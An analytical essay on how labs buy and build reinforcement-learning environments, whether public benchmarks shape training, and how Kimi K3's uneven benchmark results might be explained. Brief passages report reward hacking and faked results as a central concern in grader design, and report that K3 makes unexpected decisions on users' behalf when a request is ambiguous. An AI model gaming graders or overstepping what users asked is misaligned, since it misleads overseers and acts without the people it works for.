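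Some startups only build environments. Surge, Mercor and Turing used to supply labs mainly with data labelled by people, and now sell environments as well. One founder thought these three companies' main advantage was having experts available when a lab wants many tasks quickly. Labs also build environments themselves, and another founder had recently noticed them doing much more of it. Building in-house avoids paying a seller's profit margin and keeps a lab's training priorities secret. Software companies know their own products best, so Barber and Denain think partnerships such as OpenAI's with Shopify and Stripe often involve some work on environments or tasks.

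| What the lab pays for | Typical price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| A copy of a website | about $20,000 |
| A close copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| A quarter's contract with one supplier | hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars |
| Exclusive rights | four to five times the ordinary price |

The startup Mechanize estimates that a lab spends about $2,400 on compute for each task during reinforcement learning, so a faulty task bought for $200 could waste twelve times its price in compute.

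This helps explain why the interviewees cared most about reward hacking. They wanted a high score to mean that the model had done the task, and one founder said it takes "many many iterations" to build a grader that ensures this. Barber and Denain note that preventing reward hacking is still a top priority even though models have become better behaved. A lab researcher had a more basic complaint about copies of websites, which was that sellers have a language model write a buggy imitation of a site, leaving many environments useless. Several people found it harder to supervise the experts who write tasks than to recruit them, partly because someone has to check that the experts aren't getting a language model to do the work.

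Labs also specify how hard the tasks should be. The opening section mentioned a minimum pass rate of 2 or 3%. One interviewee suggested mixing tasks that the model solves 0%, 5% and 30% of the time. The tasks at 0% may become learnable during training, and the lab might discard a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time. The model could still learn from such a task with GRPO, since a group of eight rollouts would contain both successes and failures 94% of the time. The lab presumably drops it because compute improves the model more when used on tasks that the model usually fails.

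Coding tasks are still in great demand. Demand for mathematics tasks may be shrinking because they are easy to write but, in one founder's experience, don't transfer as well to other skills. Demand is growing for office work, such as filing expenses, building spreadsheets and making slides. The interviewee who expected this growth said that labs look for work that is both valuable and quantifiable. Requiring work to be quantifiable excludes a lot. For example, a researcher pointed out that many solutions to a coding task may pass the tests while some have better engineering trade-offs, which are hard to write a grader for.

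Eighteen interviews are enough to show what people in the business worry about and roughly what they charge, but not how much of any model's training went to each kind of task. Environment companies often don't know how their products are used after the sale. One founder said it would be "pretty hard to answer" whether customers use them for reinforcement learning or to collect good examples for supervised training. Sellers also have an interest in describing the market as growing and quality as difficult and expensive to achieve. The interviews reveal the least about labs' motives. A lab could place the same order for 500 spreadsheet tasks whether it wanted to please accountants or to raise its score on a spreadsheet benchmark.

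### Do public benchmarks set the agenda?

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in December 2025 that benchmarks do influence what labs choose to train. His *2025 LLM Year in Review* explained why he had lost trust in them. A benchmark needs tasks and an automatic way to score them, and so does reinforcement learning. A lab can therefore build environments close to the benchmark, or generate similar problems for training. Karpathy described this as a new way of training on the test set, even though the lab never uses the actual questions.

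Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder of OpenAI, had made a similar suggestion a month earlier in a podcast interview, Patel's *Ilya Sutskever* (2025). He was puzzled that models do so well on hard tests, yet when asked to fix a bug may introduce a second one, then bring back the first while fixing the second. He offered two possible explanations. One was that reinforcement learning makes models too narrowly focused, and the other was how developers choose environments. They train a model to predict nearly all the text they can get, but they have to decide what to use for reinforcement learning, and Sutskever thought that "people take inspiration from the evals" because they want good results on release day. He thought they did this inadvertently, and he based his account of how companies produce environments partly on what he had heard.

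To explain why this might matter, Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. He and his interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, agreed that the second student would probably have the better career, and Sutskever said that today's models resemble the first. The comparison shows why a score is harder to interpret after intensive practice, since an employer who knew only the contest results couldn't tell the two students apart. It doesn't show that practice is harmful, because a student who does nearly as well with a hundredth of the practice must have been more talented to begin with.

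Sutskever's explanation depends on poor transfer as well as benchmark-inspired training. If practice on benchmark-like tasks improved everything else equally, it wouldn't matter where labs got the ideas for those tasks. The single-environment experiments by Xi and colleagues support him on this point, because little of the improvement carried over. Patel concluded that labs could either keep adding environments or find a way for models to learn more from each one.

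Barber and Denain's interviews offer some indirect support for the claim that benchmarks influence labs' choices. Prime Intellect, which pays outsiders to build environments, wants some of them based on prominent benchmarks. One researcher thought the best people to write training tasks are probably those who create benchmarks that people use. But shared methods and staff don't prove that labs choose their tasks to raise public scores, and none of the interviewees is reported as saying so.

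Labs can reply that they have plenty of other guidance on what to train. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, can build training tasks from records of what its users do. The Chinese company Moonshot AI tests its models on office tasks based on problems that recur in its users' work. If customers want better spreadsheets and a lab trains its model to make them, a higher score on a spreadsheet benchmark isn't overfitting as long as the spreadsheets improve as much as the score does.

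The reply is sound but incomplete, because outsiders can't verify a private test. A lab that picks the best of many versions by their scores on a private test will gradually overfit to that test too.

### Kimi K3 on two kinds of test

Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July 2026. In its announcement, *Kimi K3* (Moonshot AI, 2026), the company wrote that the model's overall performance still trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Its table of results supports this claim more strongly for Claude Fable 5 than for GPT-5.6 Sol. Excluding one search test with incomplete scores, the other 34 results divide as follows.

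| Type of test | Against Claude Fable 5: ahead, level, behind | Against GPT-5.6 Sol: ahead, level, behind |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 3, 0, 5 | 6, 0, 2 |
| Office work, search and tool use | 4, 0, 7 | 7, 0, 4 |
| Reasoning and knowledge | 1, 0, 2 | 0, 0, 3 |
| Vision | 3, 1, 8 | 6, 1, 5 |
| All | 11, 1, 22 | 19, 1, 14 |

Counting wins is a crude way to compare models because it ignores margins. K3 beat Fable 5 by 34.8 to 34.7 on SpreadsheetBench 2 but trailed it by 9.8 points on one difficult knowledge test. Four of the vision tests also appear twice, with and without Python. Many of the models ran in different harnesses, and in some tests the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered requests that Fable 5 refused. Moonshot's modest verdict is nevertheless consistent with an outside measure. According to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, codepointer's newsletter article on Moonshot's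 technical report, the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave K3 57.1 on its index of general ability, compared with 59.9 for Fable 5 and 58.9 for Sol.

Three of the 34 tests were Moonshot's own, covering coding, slides and visual perception. K3 did not come first on any of them. If Moonshot had trained K3 too closely to its private tests, K3 should have stood out on these three.

K3 did come first on a public leaderboard that measures something different. Arena, a company that evaluates models, ranks them on front-end coding (building the part of a website or app that people see and use) by having developers choose between results without knowing which model made each one. These developers preferred K3 to every leading American model, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Notebookcheck's *Kimi K3 tops AI benchmark in a first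 for Chinese models* gives K3's rating as 1,679, ahead of Fable 5 at 1,631 and Sol at 1,618. K3's predecessor had ranked 18th.

Ratings of this kind can be converted into the chance that one model wins a comparison. On the usual scale, if D is the difference between two ratings, the chance is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

If voters had to choose between two pages, K3's 48-point lead over Fable 5 means they would pick K3's page about 57% of the time. Its 61-point lead over Sol means they would pick it about 59% of the time. The move from 18th place to first is a large change in rank, but the lead over the nearest competitors is modest.

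Moonshot's table doesn't contradict this result, because none of its tests measures which of two pages people prefer. Comparing Arena's own rankings with one another is a fairer way to check whether K3 is unusually good at front-end work. *Kimi K3 Leads Front-End Development as Claude Dominates Arena AI Rankings* (2026), a website's summary of the rankings about a week later, lists K3 first in front-end work, eighth in coding and 11th overall. Ranks exaggerate such differences when many similar models are close together, and Claude models held the top six places overall. Still, all three rankings come from the same evaluator, so front-end work does seem to be a particular strength of K3.

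### What a leaderboard can select for

A developer can do well on a public ranking without special training by testing several versions privately and publishing only the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that Meta tested 27 private variants on Arena's chat leaderboard, then called Chatbot Arena, before releasing Llama 4.

Part of the advantage is luck. Suppose all 27 variants are equally good, but chance in the voting gives each rating a standard error of 10 points. The highest of the 27 ratings will on average be about 20 points too high, or two standard errors. New votes on the winning version would remove this error. But if the variants differ, the developer may end up with the one whose style voters like best, and more votes would then confirm its lead even if the style had nothing to do with how well the model did the work.

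Singh and colleagues also found that companies had very unequal access to data from the battles. They estimated that Google had received 19.2% of it and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) had together received 29.7%. Even a little extra data of this kind could produce large gains on similar prompts. A developer can therefore overfit to a population of voters much as it can to a vision judge.

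That study covers the chat leaderboard a year before K3, so it isn't evidence that Moonshot did any of this, but it does show why a first place has several possible explanations. Votes on web pages also share a problem with WebGen-R1's judge, because a voter who compares two pages for a minute will notice the layout at once but may never try a form at the bottom.

### What is known about K3's front-end training

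Moonshot trained K3 on web development. According to codepointer's account of the technical report, web tasks gave zero reward if the project failed to build or the model faked the result. This rule gives failures no reward but doesn't rank the pages that work. K3's lead with voters would depend much more on how Moonshot graded those pages and how many web tasks it used.

Moonshot created 51.2 million sandboxes (isolated computers for the model to work in) from about 1.5 million system images during training and evaluation, or about 34 per image. Buying one task per image at $200 each would have cost about $300 million. Some images may have been variants of others, but Moonshot probably generated most of its tasks automatically instead of commissioning them from experts.

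Moonshot used reinforcement learning to produce nine specialised models, one for each combination of three domains (general, agentic and coding) and three levels of reasoning effort. It then combined them into a single model, K3, through a final distillation stage like GLM-5's. Moonshot ran different groups of tasks in different harnesses, including those of Claude Code and Codex. K3 shows little dependence on Moonshot's own harness, scoring 67.5% with it on DeepSWE, a test of new software features, and 67.3% with the much simpler mini-swe-agent.

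Some commentators inferred from K3's profile that Moonshot had designed it for agent work from the start. That may be right, but training in front-end environments is only one of several plausible reasons for its Arena result. K3 takes images as input, and Moonshot promotes its ability to correct code by looking at screenshots of a game or page. *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) describes joint reinforcement learning on text and images for an earlier Moonshot model. K3 also has more than twice as many parameters as the trillion-parameter models before it, which should help with front-end work along with everything else.

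Reasoning effort may also have contributed. At launch, K3 could run only at its maximum setting. Willison found that it used 13,241 reasoning tokens and 3,417 reply tokens to draw one pelican. If Arena's voters saw some competing models at lower settings, K3 had an advantage that didn't come from its training or design.

The link between an environment and a strength is clearer for GPU kernels, the small programs that run a model's arithmetic on graphics processors. According to codepointer, Moonshot's training included kernel tasks scored for correctness and speed against expert code, and it penalized tricks such as caching inputs or reducing precision. Moonshot then tested K3, Fable 5 and Sol on four kernel tasks, giving each model up to 24 hours. It reports that K3 was competitive with Fable 5 and did substantially better than Sol, and that an early version of K3 was doing most of the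 team's own kernel work.

The four tasks came from components of Moonshot's own models, so the test suits the company's needs and may make K3 look better than it is. But the tasks also illustrate the labs' reply, since faster kernels are valuable to Moonshot whether or not a public benchmark measures them. If K3 can write them for a component that wasn't in its training, the narrow choice isn't a flaw.

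Moonshot traces two weaknesses in K3 to its training. K3 may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf when a request is ambiguous or a small problem comes up, which Moonshot attributes to its emphasis on long, difficult tasks. In training on such tasks, a model that stops to ask a question may never finish, whereas one that guesses will sometimes succeed. Although K3 coped well with different tools, it can also become unstable if a harness fails to return all its earlier reasoning, or if a user switches to K3 in the middle of another model's session, because every harness used in training supplied that history.

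### A general factor and a second dimension

Unevenness like K3's may be peculiar to one model or part of a wider pattern. Epoch AI looked for such patterns in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), using principal component analysis. The method starts with a table of models and their benchmark scores, and puts every benchmark on a common scale with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It then finds the weighted sum of the benchmarks that varies most among the models. This is the first component. The second is the weighted sum that varies most while being uncorrelated with the first. A model's score on a benchmark is then approximately

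score = a × first component + b × second component

where a and b depend on the benchmark.

With two benchmarks, the components are the sum and the difference of the two scores. Suppose one benchmark tests agent work and the other tests vision, and two models have these standardised scores.

| Model | Agent work | Vision | Average | Half the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.5 | +0.5 | +1.0 | +0.5 |
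| B | +0.5 | +1.5 | +1.0 | −0.5 |

The models are equally good on average, and the second component describes how they differ. If scores on the two benchmarks correlate at r across all models, the first component accounts for (1 + r)/2 of the total variation. When r is 0.8, the first component accounts for 90% and the second, the difference in profile, accounts for the other 10%.

The first component in Epoch AI's analysis of benchmark scores was general capability, because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others. The second separated agentic skill from vision and mathematics. Epoch AI jokingly called it "Claudiness" because Claude models tended to be strong at agentic work for their general level and weaker at vision and mathematics.

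Moonshot's table allows a rough check on whether this pattern lasted, because it has results for two generations of models from Anthropic and OpenAI on the same tests as before.

| Models compared | 19 tests of coding, office work, search and tool use | 12 vision tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 against GPT-5.5 | Claude ahead on 16 | Claude ahead on 3 |
| Claude Fable 5 against GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude ahead on 12 | Claude ahead on 9 |

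The older pair closely fits Epoch AI's description, but the newer pair doesn't. Fable 5 led Sol on most of the vision tests but lost some of its predecessor's advantage in agentic work. These are simple counts of results from different harnesses and reasoning settings, not a new factor analysis. They still show that a company's profile can change within one generation, so an analysis of 2025 models is a poor guide to where a lab's next model will be weak.

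The method has other limits. Its general factor partly reflects release date, because newer models tend to beat older ones at almost everything. In a sample that covers several years, benchmark scores will be highly correlated for that reason alone. The second component depends on which benchmarks are included. Adding ten vision tests would make differences in vision account for more of the variation, even if the models stayed the same. Models from one company share data, methods and often code, so twenty Claude models provide far less information than twenty independent observations. Many models also lack scores on many benchmarks, so researchers have to fill the gaps or discard those models.

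A component is a pattern in scores, and analysts name it by looking at which benchmarks have large weights. A component named "agentic skill" could reflect training on many agent environments, a design that handles long conversations well, or a better harness. Even when a second component contrasts agent work with vision, a model can improve at both. Fable 5 scored higher than Opus 4.8 on all 12 vision tests and on most of the agentic ones.

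### Uneven results in late 2026

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026) describes unevenness within the strongest models. Google researchers designed the test to find mistakes on questions that are easy for people, and built its 544 questions from ones that at least one model had already got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when a model had to be right every time, over repeated tries and close variants of a question.

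Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, but that share depends on the mix of questions and isn't an error rate. If 73% of the questions had tested perception, models would have been no worse at it than at anything else. Extra reasoning helped far less with perception than with text, which is better evidence of a distinct weakness. A model that has misread a picture may still be working from the wrong facts when it reasons for longer.

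The questions also came from known failures, so the exam is good for finding weak spots but not for estimating how often they matter in ordinary use. Its distinction between success on a single try and consistent success is useful for code too. A developer who asks for one web page can try again if it is bad, but a company that generates thousands without checking them needs consistent success.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) covers work that the company's staff had given to its agents. In October, the agents completed without help an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Their success rate varied by type of work, with 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code that serves models to users.

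One would expect the opposite if models were best at whatever a program can grade. A developer can automatically test serving code for correct output and speed, as Moonshot did with kernels, whereas judging whether someone has monitored a run well takes more discretion. Training may be easier to set up for serving code but still not have made the agents good at it. The rates also depend on which tasks staff delegate. Staff who have learned what agents can't do will stop assigning it or hand over only the simpler parts, so the figures describe only the work that people thought worth delegating.

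### Training, design or difficulty

Differences in scores between tasks don't reliably show what a lab trained for, because some tasks are harder than others. Serving code may have to work inside a large system that is unlike anything public, and a small mistake can make the whole change useless. An agent monitoring a run, by contrast, can miss a detail and still raise the alarm when it should. The time a person needs for each task doesn't capture this difference in difficulty. OpenAI's gap of 54 points could exist even if the agents had practised both kinds of work equally.

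Comparing several models on the same tasks removes much of this problem. On one vision test, Opus 4.8 trailed GPT-5.5 while Fable 5 led Sol. K3 ranked higher for web pages than for other coding. Task difficulty can't explain these differences, so they must come from the models or the settings in which they ran.

Some of the vision problem comes from the setting. ZeroBench is a set of very hard questions about images. When Moonshot gave five models five tries at each question, the models answered between 17% and 23% of the questions correctly at least once. With Python, and without retraining, the range rose to between 34% and 46%. Python lets a model crop an image, enlarge a detail or count pixels, so the models evidently could reason well enough to solve many of the questions but couldn't extract the facts from the image at first sight. This fits the finding in *Humanity's First Exam* that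 reasoning alone does little for perception. Both results suggest that the way an image enters the model is one cause, though training could also teach a model to look more carefully.

Design seems a less likely cause of K3's uneven results in cybersecurity. The US standards agency NIST found that K3 scored 32% on its tests, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24%. But in 41 attempts, K3 never wrote an exploit that could run arbitrary code on the target, while the most capable models succeeded in 20 of 41 on average. *Kimi K3*, arxiviq's summary of the technical report, mentions a similar split in Moonshot's own results. K3 found 16 previously unknown flaws in open-source software, but failed to produce a working exploit in 75% of tests that required taking control of an operating system's core.

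K3 often obtained the pieces of an attack without completing it, got stuck in unproductive debugging or submitted too early. These are all failures to finish a long job, and Surge's training greatly reduced such failures in Kimi K2.7 Code for ordinary software. Moonshot may have had few environments for exploits, or may have avoided them because the skill is dangerous. Either would be a choice about training, and the scores are consistent with both. An all-or-nothing test also makes a modest weakness look like a complete inability.

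To attribute a strength to particular environments, a lab would have to train the same starting model twice, with and without them, and compare both versions on tests that it did not use to design the tasks. The small experiments on games and web pages came close to this. Repeating all of the training would be extremely expensive for a model of K3's size, but Moonshot trained specialised models, so it could more cheaply retrain only the coding specialist without the web tasks. It could then have people compare the two specialists' pages to see how much of the lead on Arena remained.
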